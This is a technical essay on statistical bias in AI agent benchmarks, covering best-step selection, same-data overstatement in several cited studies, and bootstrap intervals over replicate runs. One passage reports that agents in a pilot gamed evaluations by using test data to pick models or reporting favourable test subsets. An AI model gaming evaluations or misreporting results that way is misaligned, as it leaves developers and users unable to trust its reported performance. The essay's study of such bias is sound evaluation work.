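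*ResearchGym* (2026) reports both the average over runs and the best of k runs, which it describes as the agent's ceiling. An agent's best of k is not comparable with another agent's average, or with the best of a different number of runs.

### When the premises do not hold

The calculations above assume equally good steps, which gives the largest bias for a given amount of independent noise. If the agent improves, the early steps have little chance of getting the lowest score. If the first 10 of 20 steps are clearly worse and the last 10 are equally good, the choice is effectively among 10 steps, and the expected reported score with independent noise is 2.32 instead of 2.18.

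Smaller improvements reduce the bias less than one might expect. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options with equally spaced true values. In their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), they report that an error in the original simulation had made the bias appear to fall too quickly. The corrected figures, in standard errors, are:

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Overstatement of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best option |
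|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper gave 0.22 for a gap of one standard error and 0.05 for a gap of two. Some bias remains even when the choice is usually correct, because the best option is more likely to be chosen when its score is lucky. In the agent example, one standard error is 0.44, so an agent whose last few steps each lower the true Q95 by less than that will still have a noticeable bias.

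The bias also disappears if the test set contains every case of interest. If a user needs predictions for exactly 100 known materials and the evaluator scores all 100, the smallest score is the true error of the best step on those materials, provided that scoring the same model twice gives the same result. Most benchmarks use their test cases as a sample from a larger population, so this exception seldom applies, and even when it does, it does not solve the problem of oracle selection.

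Using separate selection and reporting sets breaks the third premise. The current version of *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) does this by showing agents only validation scores. After 100 steps, the benchmark software takes the code with the best validation score and evaluates it once on a test set that the agent has never seen. The test score has no same-data bias, and oracle selection is not a concern because the choice uses only scores that the agent saw. Every agent gets the same number of steps, though a longer search could still find better code.

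A fresh set of cases helps only if its scores are right on average. Researchers had used models that predict employment to evaluate rules for assigning refugees to cities. Bastani and colleagues built simulated data in which no rule could beat random assignment, yet this standard evaluation showed gains of about 60%. Splitting the data so that one model chooses the rule and another evaluates it may not solve the problem, because both models can be wrong in the same direction. An agent benchmark would have the same weakness if its "true" answers came from a simulator or judge with systematic errors. An agent could choose steps that exploit those errors, and fresh cases scored the same way would not reveal it.

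The simple argument also assumes that the agent's work does not depend on the test scores, but some benchmarks give agents those scores during the run. *TraceML* gives them unlimited use of a local grader, so the same test cases can guide the work and determine the final score. The agent may keep a change because it scored well by luck, and then build on it. Even the last step's score is then biased, although nobody picked the best step afterwards.

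Cawley and Talbot show how such feedback can eventually make the model worse. They tuned a classifier on 1,000 simulated data sets of 64 cases each to minimise its cross-validation error. Cross-validation repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. Averaged over the data sets, the cross-validation error fell throughout the tuning, but the error on new data fell for about 30 to 40 iterations and then slowly rose, as the tuning began to fit peculiarities of the 64 cases.

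### What a best-step report can answer

Studying the best step makes sense when the question is what the agent achieved at any point during a run. In replicate 5, the agent built a good model and then submitted a bad one. The final score alone would not show this, and a developer would want to know it because the remedy might be a better stopping rule rather than a better language model.

For this question, the target is min E(t), the true error of the best step. The two inequalities in the proof show that, on average, the best score on the selection set underestimates this error and the fresh score of the chosen step overestimates it. In the agent example, these scores average 2.20 and 3.00. The fresh score is too high because the evaluator sometimes chooses a step that isn't truly the best. Reporting both scores gives a rough idea of where the target lies, although each has sampling error.

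Van Hasselt points out that for most kinds of data, no estimator of the best option's value is unbiased in every case. He simulated 30 advertisements, shown to a total of 300,000 visitors, with true click rates spread evenly between 2% and 5%. The highest observed rate was closer to the true maximum than any of the cross-validation estimates he tried, which use separate data to choose an advertisement and to score it. When he simulated 3,000 advertisements with the total still at 300,000 visitors, the highest observed rate became the least accurate estimate. A best-step score is therefore most defensible when there are few steps and each score is precise.

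A best-step report can also describe what a user would get, if the user can reliably check results. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), agents can request their official score as often as they like. They are told that the best submitted state counts, and that they should keep their best version in place because the final check grades whatever is there. These agents can see which step scored best and return to it, so reporting that step doesn't credit them with information they lacked. The official score can still have same-data bias, since the agents use it to choose the step.

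Outside a benchmark, the user's checker might be a set of cases with known answers. The evaluator can imitate this by choosing each run's best step on a selection set as large as the user's would be, then scoring that step on a fresh set. In the agent example, a user with 100 cases could expect a Q95 of about 3.00, which is much better than the average of 4.20 for the models the agent submitted but worse than the 2.20 in the best-step report. A user with 20 cases would choose less reliably and might get a worse model.

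## How large the overstatement has been in measured cases

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured same-data bias directly. They tested loops in which a language model rewrites its own instructions, scores the new versions on a small selection set and keeps the best one. They also scored the instructions on 600 fresh cases. With 16 selection cases, the loops' final scores were 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on the fresh cases. With 256, they were 1 to 5 points higher. In other searches, the gap has ranged from almost zero to large enough that apparent gains became losses on new data.

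### Loops that rewrite their own instructions

Each loop began with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 generations, the model was given the current instruction and four examples of its mistakes, then wrote four new versions. The best of these replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on the selection set, which never changed. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Hu and Tang used two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They fixed their hypotheses before the first run.

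The table gives averages over eight loops, in percentage points. The gap is final accuracy on the selection set minus accuracy on fresh cases. The real gain is the improvement in accuracy on fresh cases over the starting instruction.

| Task (model size) | Gap, 16 cases | Gap, 64 cases | Gap, 256 cases | Real gain, 16 cases | Real gain, 256 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (1.5B) | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
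| TREC (7B) | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| Banking77 (1.5B) | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K (1.5B) | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

On Banking77, the loops with 16 selection cases raised their selection-set scores by 12.5 points, while their accuracy on fresh cases fell slightly. On TREC, the loops genuinely improved, and those with more selection cases improved more because they chose better.

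These gaps are smaller than the simplest calculation would predict. An accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 12 points on 16 cases. If all 80 rewrites in a loop were equally good and had independent noise, the highest score would on average be too high by about 2.4 standard errors, or 30 points. But the rewrites were all scored on the same 16 cases, so they shared part of their noise, and many were clearly worse than the instruction they were compared with. In separate runs where Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on fresh cases, only 4% to 39% of those written after the first generation were improvements.

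The gap grew more slowly as the loops continued. With 16 cases, it averaged 7.6 points in the first three generations, 11.8 in the next seven and 13.6 in the last ten, after subtracting the luck in the starting instruction's score.

The overstatement persisted with a newer model and a better starting point. When Qwen3.5-4B started from an instruction that an earlier loop had improved, the reported gains from loops with 16 cases were 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, while the real changes were −2.2 and 0.0.

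Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a widely used program that improves instructions and returns the candidate with the best validation score. With 16 validation cases, GEPA gained 38.8 points on TREC and 18.8 on Banking77 judged by its validation scores, but the real gains were 19.2 and 1.2. With 256 cases, the apparent and real gains differed by at most 3 points, although GEPA tried far fewer candidates for the same number of evaluations. These differences don't apply to GEPA's published results, which come from separate test sets.

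### What a small audit set can correct

Hu and Tang tested a remedy that scores only the first and current instructions on 64 cases that the loop never uses for selection. This takes 128 extra evaluations, compared with 1,280 for the search when the selection set has 16 cases.

Across 151 loops with 16 selection cases, the loops' own reports overstated the gain by 10.8 points on average. Their root-mean-square error, which includes both bias and random error, was 15.5 points. The audit removed the average bias and cut the root-mean-square error to 5.7 points. It would have been 10.7 points with an audit of 16 cases and 4.4 with one of 128.

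An error of 5.7 points is still large when the average real gain was 6.2. A small audit can even be less accurate than the biased score if the selection set is large. For loops with 256 selection cases, the loops' own reports had a root-mean-square error of 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 for the 64-case audit. But the audit's errors are random, unlike the bias, so averaging over replicates reduces them, provided that each replicate has its own audit cases.

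### Choosing a submission by its test score

MLE-bench tests agents on past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. An agent builds many models during a run, compares them on validation data and submits one. The medal rate is the share of runs that would have won at least a bronze medal.

Toledo and colleagues (2025) asked how the medal rate would change if agents submitted the model with the best test score. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate rose by 9 to 13 percentage points. This is oracle selection, since no competitor has the test scores. The increase means that the agents had often built a better model than the one they submitted. Some of the gain may be luck that would not carry over to new data, because the same test scores were used to choose the submission and decide the medal.

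Earlier work had also found that agents' test results could get worse as a search went on, and attributed this to overfitting to the validation data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspected that the scoring was the cause. Agents had been choosing their own validation data and reporting their own scores, so one model might be scored on easier cases than another, and a bug could give a useless model a perfect score.

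The AIRA2 system splits the labelled data once, using 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for choosing the final submission. Agents cannot see the answers in the last two parts, and separate software calculates every score. Its developers ran it on 30 competitions, three times each, and compared it with a version that kept the old scoring. They measured each submission's percentile rank, roughly the percentage of human competitors it would have beaten.

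| Scoring method | Percentile rank after 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agents score their own models | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed, hidden validation data | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Each figure has a standard error of about 4 points. Elsewhere the paper puts the benefit at 13.0 and 18.4 points, slightly less than the table implies. With the new scoring, choosing by test score would have added only about 4 more points. This can't be compared directly with the 9 to 13 points in medal rate, because the measure and the agents are different.

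Choosing the final submission on the data that guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it on the separate 10%. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation, rather than memorised data, caused the earlier decline. But the bias from reusing the search data also comes from noise in the scores, so their finding is about the source of the noise. When every model gets the same cases, much of the noise is shared and does not affect the choice. The new method also hid the answers and prevented agents from calculating their own scores, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these changes.

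### Searches for chemistry formulas

Density functional theory lets chemists calculate a molecule's energy from the density of its electrons. One part of the calculation, the exchange–correlation functional, has to be approximated, and researchers have proposed more than 200 formulas for it. In *Agentic Discovery of Exchange-Correlation Density Functionals*, Duston, Liang and colleagues (2026) had agents revise ωB97M-V, one of the best of these formulas. Software fitted each new formula's parameters to training reactions and scored the formula on validation reactions. The researchers reserved a test set for the final report.

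The errors below are weighted root-mean-square errors in kcal/mol. The original formula had a lower error on the test reactions than on the validation reactions, so the change in error relative to that formula is more informative than the raw gap between the two sets.

| Formula | Validation error | Test error | Change in validation error | Change in test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ωB97M-V (starting point) | 4.02 | 3.64 | | |
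| SAFS26-a | 3.65 | 3.41 | −9% | −6% |
| SAFS26-b | 3.78 | 3.44 | −6% | −5% |
| AFS26-a | 3.74 | 3.78 | −7% | +4% |
| AFS26-b | 3.65 | 3.96 | −9% | +9% |
| Best from a less varied search | 3.64 | 4.09 | −9% | +12% |

Three formulas have almost the same validation error, about 3.65, but their test errors range from 3.41 to 4.09. Two of them have a higher test error than the formula the agents started with, which the validation errors did not show. The paper's headline improvement of about 9% for SAFS26-a is measured on the validation and test reactions combined. On the test reactions alone, the improvement is about 6%.

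The two AFS26 formulas came from agents built on GPT 5.4, and the other three came from agents built on ByteDance's Seed 2.0. The language model does not fully explain the failures, because the worst test result also came from Seed 2.0. In that search, Duston and colleagues had removed the features that kept the candidates varied, and the agents mostly made small additions to the current best formula. Only four of the final formula's 65 numerical parameters were newly fitted, and the other 61 came unchanged from its parent.

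Extending one search from 400 to 800 iterations also increased the overstatement, as the validation error fell slightly while the test error rose substantially. The reactions in each set stayed the same, so a difference in difficulty between the sets cannot explain the change. The search had gradually adapted to the validation reactions by keeping hundreds of small changes that improved the validation score.

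Chandrasekhar and Barati Farimani (2026), in *Agent-Guided Discovery of Exchange—Correlation Functionals with Physics-based Validation*, ran searches of about 400 fits each with agents built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They compared the results with GAS22, a formula that an evolutionary search without language models had found earlier. Three leading agent-designed formulas had lower validation errors than GAS22 (3.14 to 3.36, against 3.46) but higher test errors (3.82 to 3.90, against 3.60).

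Compared with ωB97M-V, by contrast, the formula that the researchers studied most closely, O159, reduced the validation error by 5.7% and the test error by 11.7%, so its advantage was larger on the reactions not used in the search. This is probably because the two sets contain different chemistry. The split assigns whole groups of related reactions to one set or the other, and about half of the 1,152 test reactions are of a single kind. A difference between validation and test results therefore reflects both same-data bias and a change in the type of problem. The same caution applies to the table from Duston and colleagues, who used the same collection of reactions.

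### Forecasts tested on later years

In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, Shin (2026) gave an agent 23 professional forecasters' predictions of economic growth in the euro area and asked it to find a better way of combining them. The agent could edit one script, and a fixed program scored each version on 65 quarters, from late 2000 to the end of 2016. Three separate searches tried 661 versions in total. Shin assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches had finished, so the agent's workspace never contained them.

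The table gives the root-mean-square error of the method each search chose, divided by that of a simple average of the forecasts. A value below 1 means the method had a lower error than the simple average.

| Search | 2000–2016 (search sample) | 2017–2025 | 2017–2025 without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| 2 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| 3 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |

All three methods beat the simple average and the best previously published methods in the search sample, and two still did so on the later data. The search-sample score was a poor predictor of which methods would keep their advantage. Method 3 had scored better than method 1 in the search sample but did worse than the simple average on the later data. In an earlier version of the paper, Shin traces most of method 2's later advantage to a correction for the forecasters' recent bias. A component that had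 produced much of method 3's apparent improvement made its later forecasts worse.

The later period included the COVID-19 pandemic, so the fall in performance does not measure same-data bias alone. Without the four quarters of 2020, method 1's relative error was 0.861, almost the same as in the search sample. The later sample also has only 36 quarters, and none of the three methods differs significantly from the simple average at the 5% level. Shin adds that the language model may have learned about the later period in training, which would make the test too easy.

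### Test scores that the agent never saw

The agents in *Automating ML for Science* tried to improve published models on 25 tasks from 20 scientific benchmarks. They had access only to training and validation data, and a separate agent scored their submissions on a test set. The researchers adopted this setup after a pilot in which agents worked directly with the original code and data. In 5 of the 12 pilot tasks, agents gamed the evaluation, for example by using test data to choose a model or reporting results on a favourable part of the test set.

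The main results are therefore free of the bias that an agent's own search would cause. The four agents improved the test score by between 4.4% and 10.4% on average over the 20 benchmarks. These averages don't measure how much higher the validation scores were.

Agents improved the best published result on every benchmark, but this finding involves another selection because it uses whichever of the four agents had the best test score on each benchmark. Claude Opus, the best agent on average, fell below the published result on two benchmarks, and Codex did so on four. The winners' improvements average 13.2%, compared with 10.4% for Claude Opus alone, and the smallest winning margin was 1.1%. Some of the difference between the two averages must reflect real strengths of different agents on different tasks, and some of it is probably luck.

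### Why the gap can stay small

Some long searches produce hardly any overstatement. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had Claude-based agents improve models on eight machine-learning tasks, including image recognition and language modelling. The agents made as many as several hundred attempts per task and saw a validation score after each one. Validation results stayed close to fresh results on all eight tasks.

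In a second experiment, the agents learned only whether each attempt had beaten the best so far. They did at least as well on fresh data as agents that saw the full scores. On the five classification tasks, which had 5,000 to 50,000 validation cases, validation and fresh accuracy differed by 0.0 to 1.9 percentage points.

Bertran and colleagues explain this through compression. A model can score well by luck only if the search had enough freedom to find a lucky one. If a short description is enough to specify the result, the search could have ended in only a limited number of ways. Let M be the number of possible descriptions, fixed before anyone looks at the validation data, and let n be the number of validation cases. For scores between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of the M resulting models has a validation score within

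√( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) )

of its true score. M appears only inside a logarithm, so even a very large number of possibilities adds little when n is large. With yes-or-no feedback, 50 attempts and a limit of seven improvements, there are about 14 million ways to reach the seventh improvement. For 5,000 cases and 95% confidence across all seven improvements, the limit is 4.7 percentage points. A sharper version of the formula gives between 0.6 and 2.5 points for the tasks they tested.

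The same calculation gives 21 points for 256 cases and 83 points for 16, and the second figure is too large to be a useful guarantee. The argument is therefore compatible with the large gaps Hu and Tang found.

Bertran and colleagues tested whether successful strategies have short descriptions by having one agent summarise another's strategy in at most 32 tokens. A new agent, given only this summary and the training data, came within 5% of the original validation result, or beat it, at 38 of 41 points where the original agent had made an improvement.

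They then tried to make the method fail. They told agents to do whatever it took to maximise validation performance, let them see the individual validation cases, and for several tasks shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 points, the validation result was now more than 10% better than the fresh one. New agents working from short summaries, this time of up to 128 tokens, reproduced none of these 38 results and all but 6 of the other 64.

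In the summary experiment, the mathematical guarantee covers the model that the new agent builds, not the original. It also assumes that the language model had not already memorised the validation data. Some kinds of results may not have a short description. For example, a chemistry formula with hundreds of small changes, each kept because it helped on the validation set, may be hard to summarise in a few words without losing the numbers that make its score look good.

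### What separates large gaps from small ones

The size of the selection set explains much of the difference between these studies. When candidates are equally good, 16 times as many cases should reduce the bias by a factor of four. Hu and Tang's gaps fell by factors of about four on GSM8K and five on Banking77, where the loops made little or no real progress. The gaps fell by a factor of about 12 on TREC, where the loops made a lot of progress. A larger drop is expected there because more cases make real differences between candidates easier to detect. The smallest gaps are uncertain by about 0.8 points, so the factor of 12 is approximate.

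More candidates increase the bias, but their number alone is a poor guide to its size. GAS22 had the lowest validation error among nearly 30,000 formulas, yet it did better on the test reactions than formulas from searches of about 400 fits. How the candidates differ and how the search uses its feedback matter more. Choosing once among small changes to one model produces little bias, but a search that keeps hundreds of such changes can still adapt to the selection set. Separate validation cases for each candidate, or direct access to the answers, increase the bias further.

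The studies also measure different things:

| Study | Basis of the choice | Difference found | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and Tang | Accuracy on 16 to 256 cases | 1 to 20 points | Same-data bias |
| Bertran and colleagues | Accuracy on 5,000 to 50,000 cases | 0.0 to 1.9 points | Same-data bias |
| Toledo and colleagues | Test score | 9 to 13 points in medal rate | Oracle selection, possibly with some luck |
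| Hambardzumyan and colleagues | Test score | About 4 points in percentile rank | Oracle selection, possibly with some luck |
| Duston and colleagues | Validation error | Gains of 6–9% became anything from a 6% gain to a 12% loss | Same-data bias mixed with different chemistry |
| Chandrasekhar and Barati Farimani | Validation error | 3–9% better than GAS22 became 6–8% worse | Same-data bias mixed with different chemistry |
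| Shin | Error over 65 quarters | Two of three methods still beat the simple average | Same-data bias mixed with a different period |

### The missing evidence on tail percentiles

Few studies isolate the effect of choosing a step by a tail percentile, and none of the studies above do. They choose by accuracy, competition score or root-mean-square error. Root-mean-square error is the closest to a tail percentile because squaring gives large errors extra weight. In Shin's later data, the four quarters of 2020 account for about 87% of the simple average's total squared error, so a few cases can dominate this measure too.

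The bias is probably larger for a 95th percentile than for an average over the same cases, unless the tail is so heavy that the average is noisier. If 20 equally good steps with independent noise are each scored on 100 cases with exponentially distributed errors, choosing the step with the lowest mean error understates that error by about 19%, compared with the 27% already calculated for the 95th percentile. With 5,000 cases, the figures fall to about 3% and 4%. These figures are calculated, and how far real agents' steps depart from the assumptions has not been measured.

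## Bootstrap intervals over replicate runs

In the agent example, the best steps of the five replicates average 3.00 on fresh test cases. Another five replicates would give a different average, and a report should show how different it might be. Many evaluators use the bootstrap for this, which estimates the uncertainty of a result from the spread of the data behind it. The bootstrap needs no formula for the standard error, so it works the same way for a mean, a median or a percentile.

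### The procedure

For n replicates, the evaluator does the following:

1. Draw n scores at random from the n observed scores, with replacement, so that one score may appear several times and another not at all. The result is a resample.
2. Compute the statistic of interest, such as the mean, on the resample.
3. Repeat the first two steps many times.
4. Sort the results and take their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% interval.

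This gives the percentile interval. Ideally, the evaluator would run the agent in many new sets of five and see how the mean varied. That costs too much, so the five observed runs stand in for all the runs the agent might have made. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, describes this as an extension of the routine practice of replacing an unknown standard deviation with an estimate. The bootstrap replaces the whole unknown distribution with an estimate.

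The best steps' fresh-set scores are 2.9, 3.2, 2.7, 3.1 and 3.1. One resample might be 3.1, 2.7, 2.7, 3.2 and 2.9, with a mean of 2.92. Five draws with five possibilities each make 5⁵ = 3,125 ordered resamples, few enough for a computer to list them all. Their means range from 2.70 to 3.20. The percentile interval runs from the 2.5th percentile of these means, 2.82, to the 97.5th, 3.14.

Ten runs have ten billion ordered resamples, so for all but very small samples the software draws some at random. Bradley Efron, who invented the bootstrap, suggested in 1993 that 1,000 are enough for an interval. Hesterberg recommends at least 10,000 when accuracy matters, since computers are now much faster. Extra resamples reduce only the random error from drawing them. They add no information about the agent, and their means still centre on the observed average rather than the true one, so if selection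 has biased the scores, the interval is biased too.

### Why a few runs give too narrow an interval

The traditional alternative is the t interval,

mean ± t × s/√n,

where s is the standard deviation of the scores and t is a multiplier that depends on the number of runs. In the example s is 0.20, and for five runs t is 2.776, so the interval is 2.75 to 3.25. It is 0.50 wide, compared with 0.32 for the percentile interval.

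Part of the difference arises because the bootstrap in effect divides by n when it estimates the variance. The usual formula for s divides by n − 1 to correct for the five scores lying closer, on average, to their own mean than to the true mean. Without this correction, the estimated standard error of the mean is too small by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), which is 0.894 for five runs. The 3,125 resample means have a standard deviation of 0.080, while s/√5 is 0.089.

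The rest of the difference in width comes from the multiplier. For normally distributed scores, a multiplier of 1.96 would be right if the evaluator knew the true spread. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the t interval uses 2.776 instead, a correction the percentile interval lacks. Together, the two effects make the percentile interval about 63% as wide as the t interval.

Hesterberg calculated how this affects coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. The table gives his results for normally distributed scores, plus a row for three runs calculated with the same formula.

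| Runs | Understatement of the standard error | 1.96 divided by t | Coverage of a "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.816 | 0.456 | 75% |
| 5 | 0.894 | 0.706 | 85% |
| 10 | 0.949 | 0.866 | 90% |
| 20 | 0.975 | 0.936 | 93% |
| 40 | 0.987 | 0.969 | 94% |

Small samples also have few distinct resamples. The order of the draws does not affect the mean, so three runs give only 10 and five runs give 126. In the example, two of the scores are equal and some other combinations have the same mean, so the 3,125 ordered resamples produce only 24 different means.

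With three runs, the 95% percentile interval always extends from the lowest score to the highest. This is because the chance of drawing the lowest score three times is 1 in 27, or 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% cut from each tail. If scores are equally likely to fall on either side of the true mean, all three fall on the same side a quarter of the time and the interval misses the mean, so its coverage is 75%.

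Adding tasks does not correct the bootstrap standard error if the evaluator keeps the tasks fixed and redraws only the runs within each task, because the understatement depends on the number of runs per task. With three runs per task, the standard error is about 18% too small (a factor of 0.816), even with 500 tasks. Hesterberg encountered a more extreme case at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, where a survey had two people in each sampling group, so the bootstrap standard error would have been about 29% too small.

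One remedy is to draw n − 1 scores instead of n. Another, called the bootknife, leaves out one score at random and draws n from the rest. Both correct the standard error of a mean, but neither accounts for uncertainty in the estimated spread.

### Other types of interval

The expanded percentile interval uses the ordinary resamples but takes percentiles further out in the tails. For five runs, it uses roughly the 0.1st and 99.9th percentiles instead of the 2.5th and 97.5th. These percentiles are chosen to match the t interval when the resample means are roughly normal.

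The BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated) interval, which Efron introduced in 1987, also changes the percentiles, but to adjust for skewness and for bias in the middle of the bootstrap distribution. As Hesterberg points out, it does not correct for the understated standard error or the uncertain spread, so it does not solve the main problem with five runs.

The studentized interval, or bootstrap t, replaces the multiplier from the t table with one estimated from the data. For each resample, the software computes

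t* = (resample mean − observed mean) / (standard error of the resample).

The interval extends from the mean minus q(97.5) × SE to the mean minus q(2.5) × SE, where q(2.5) and q(97.5) are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of t* and SE is the standard error calculated from the original scores.

The five methods give these results for the example:

| Interval | Ends | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 2.82 to 3.14 | 0.32 |
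| BCa | about 2.8 to 3.1 | about 0.3 |
| Expanded percentile | 2.74 to 3.18 | 0.44 |
| t | 2.75 to 3.25 | 0.50 |
| Studentized | 2.42 to 3.20 | 0.79 |

The studentized interval is so wide partly because some resamples have almost no spread. In 35 of the 3,125 resamples, all five draws have the same score, so the standard error is zero and t* is infinite. Many others contain only scores of 3.1 and 3.2. The 97.5th percentile of t* is 6.5, which pushes the lower end of the interval below every observed score.

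Hesterberg compared all of these methods except BCa on simulated data. When the data were normal, the t and studentized intervals had close to the right coverage even in very small samples. The expanded percentile interval did much better than the ordinary percentile interval but was still poor with five observations.

When the data came from an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail, every method produced too many intervals that lay entirely below the true mean. For an error metric, such an interval makes the agent look too good. The t interval was more accurate than the percentile interval up to about 34 observations, but the expanded percentile interval was more accurate than the t interval from seven observations onward. The studentized interval did best, needing about 100 observations to bring the miss rate on each side within a tenth of the intended 2.5%, compared with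 about 2,400 for the percentile interval and about 4,800 for the t interval. The published version, Hesterberg (2015), gives the general rule that percentile intervals are less accurate than t intervals in small samples and more accurate in larger ones.

The bootstrap has a better record in the wider literature. *Quantifying Uncertainty* (2024) reviews studies that compared bootstrap intervals with a conventional baseline. Apart from one early study, it finds only three in which the baseline beat the best bootstrap method. In one, with samples of 13 and 15, the conventional intervals were marginally better. In another, on correlations between normally distributed variables, BCa intervals contained the true correlation about 93% to 94% of the time, and the conventional ones close to 95%. These results suggest that BCa is reasonable for moderate samples, but they may not apply to a sample of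 five, which is far smaller than even the sample of 13.

For five scores without obvious skew, the t interval is therefore the safer default. With strongly skewed scores, none of the methods is reliable. The agent's submitted models score 3.0, 3.1, 2.8, 3.3 and 8.8, with a mean of 4.20. The t interval is 1.00 to 7.40, although nothing in the data suggests that the mean could be as low as 1. The percentile interval, 2.94 to 6.52, follows the shape of the data better, but its upper end depends entirely on how often the 8.8 appears in the resamples. If one run in five goes this badly wrong, about a third of all sets of five runs will contain no such run. Any of these intervals computed from such a set would lie close to 3 and would not reflect the risk of a bad run.

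### What to resample

Hesterberg's general rule is to resample data the same way they were drawn. An agent evaluation contains runs, steps and test cases, so the evaluator has to decide which of them to resample.

The evaluator should resample whole runs and keep each run's steps together, because those steps share the agent's early decisions, code and mistakes. Five runs of 20 steps produce 100 step scores, but resampling those scores individually would treat them as independent, a mistake statisticians call pseudo-replication. If any two scores in a run have correlation ρ, treating the run's m steps as independent understates the standard error of their average by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). For 20 steps and a correlation of 0.75, the factor is 3.9.

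*Peer Reporting* shows the effect in simulated surveys where each participant reports on several acquaintances. Resampling individual reports from the pooled data gave intervals that were too narrow. Resampling participants, each with all their reports, came closest to 95% coverage. Resampling the acquaintances as well made the intervals too wide. In an agent benchmark, runs correspond to participants and steps to their reports.

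Whether to resample runs or test cases depends on the question. The interval of 2.82 to 3.14 comes from resampling runs, so it describes how the average might change if the agent made five new runs and the evaluator scored them on the same cases. It does not describe how the average might change with different cases.

Suppose all five replicates use the same 100 fresh cases. A different 100 cases might by chance include more hard ones and raise every score by 0.4, about one standard error. The scores would then be 3.3, 3.6, 3.1, 3.5 and 3.5, and the percentile interval would be 3.22 to 3.54. This interval is as wide as the original but does not overlap it.

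A rough calculation shows how much uncertainty the percentile interval leaves out. The standard error for 100 exponential errors is 0.44. If the noise in any two runs' scores has a correlation of 0.75, the noise shared by all runs has a standard deviation of 0.44 × √0.75 = 0.38, which averaging over runs does not reduce. Combined with the 0.09 from differences between runs, this gives the average a standard error of about 0.39 and an interval of roughly 2.2 to 3.8, nearly five times as wide as the percentile interval.

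For an interval that accounts for new cases, the evaluator can draw 100 cases with replacement, recompute each run's 95th percentile on that set, and average over the runs. If the runs stay fixed, the interval describes how the same five models would do on new cases.

Bootstrap intervals work less well for a tail percentile than for a mean. Hesterberg warns that the bootstrap is poor for statistics that depend on a few observations in a small sample, and that it fails completely for the maximum. For one model's 95th percentile on 100 cases, the percentile interval runs roughly from the 89th smallest error to the 98th. For any continuous error distribution, the true 95th percentile lies above the 98th smallest error in about 12% of test sets. The interval therefore covers the true value about 88% of the time instead of 95%, and nearly all the misses make the model look too good.

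### Covering new runs and new cases together

The right way to cover both depends on which cases each run is scored on. In the agent example, each run produces one model, and the evaluator scores that model on every case. The errors form a table with five rows, one per run, and 100 columns, one per case. Statisticians call such data crossed.

Owen's *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) proposes resampling the rows and columns of crossed data independently and keeping the entries where the drawn rows and columns meet. If run 2 is drawn twice and case 17 three times, the error of run 2 on case 17 counts six times. The evaluator then recomputes the five percentiles and their average. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) uses this method for experiments in which many people respond to the same words. It also cites McCullagh's 2000 proof that no resampling method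 gives exactly the right variance for crossed data.

For a mean, the pigeonhole method counts the noise specific to each run-case pair about three times. With 500 pairs, that noise is usually a small part of the total, so the error is minor. The interval still understates the uncertainty because there are only five runs.

In coding benchmarks, by contrast, the agent usually starts afresh on each task and attempts it several times, so every run belongs to a single task. A two-stage bootstrap resamples the tasks, then resamples the runs within each chosen task. The resulting intervals account for variation across both tasks and runs, but they tend to be too wide.

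A simpler method is to redraw the tasks and keep each task's runs together. Let B be the variance between the tasks' true success rates and W the variance between runs of one task. With N tasks and k runs each, the variance of the overall average is

(B + W/k) / N.

The observed task averages already have variance B + W/k, because each includes noise from its own runs. Resampling whole tasks reproduces that variance. Resampling the runs as well counts much of the run noise twice.

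The job-search company Indeed tested these methods on simulated answers from a language model that gave the right label 70% of the time. Indeed repeated each experiment 2,000 times, using 200 inputs with up to five runs per input.

| Method | Coverage | Average width (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One run per input, redraw inputs | 96.0% | 12.7 |
| Five runs per input, redraw inputs with all their runs | 95.2% | 5.9 |
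| Two-stage: redraw inputs, then their runs | 98.9% | 7.8 |
| Redraw inputs, then pick one of the five runs | 100.0% | 12.7 |

The BCa correction made no measurable difference here. Another method took the majority answer of the five runs for each input, and none of its intervals contained the true 70% because it measures the accuracy of the majority answer rather than that of a single run. With two possible labels, the majority of three independent runs that are each right 70% of the time is right 78% of the time.

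The inputs in Indeed's simulation differed very little in difficulty, which exaggerates the excess width of the two-stage method's intervals. When tasks differ a lot and repeated runs mostly agree, the two methods give similar results. The simulation also had at least 100 inputs in every setting, and Indeed notes that a 2007 study by Field and Welsh, with far fewer groups, found that redrawing whole groups consistently underestimated the variance. Neither method is well calibrated on a benchmark with only a few tasks.

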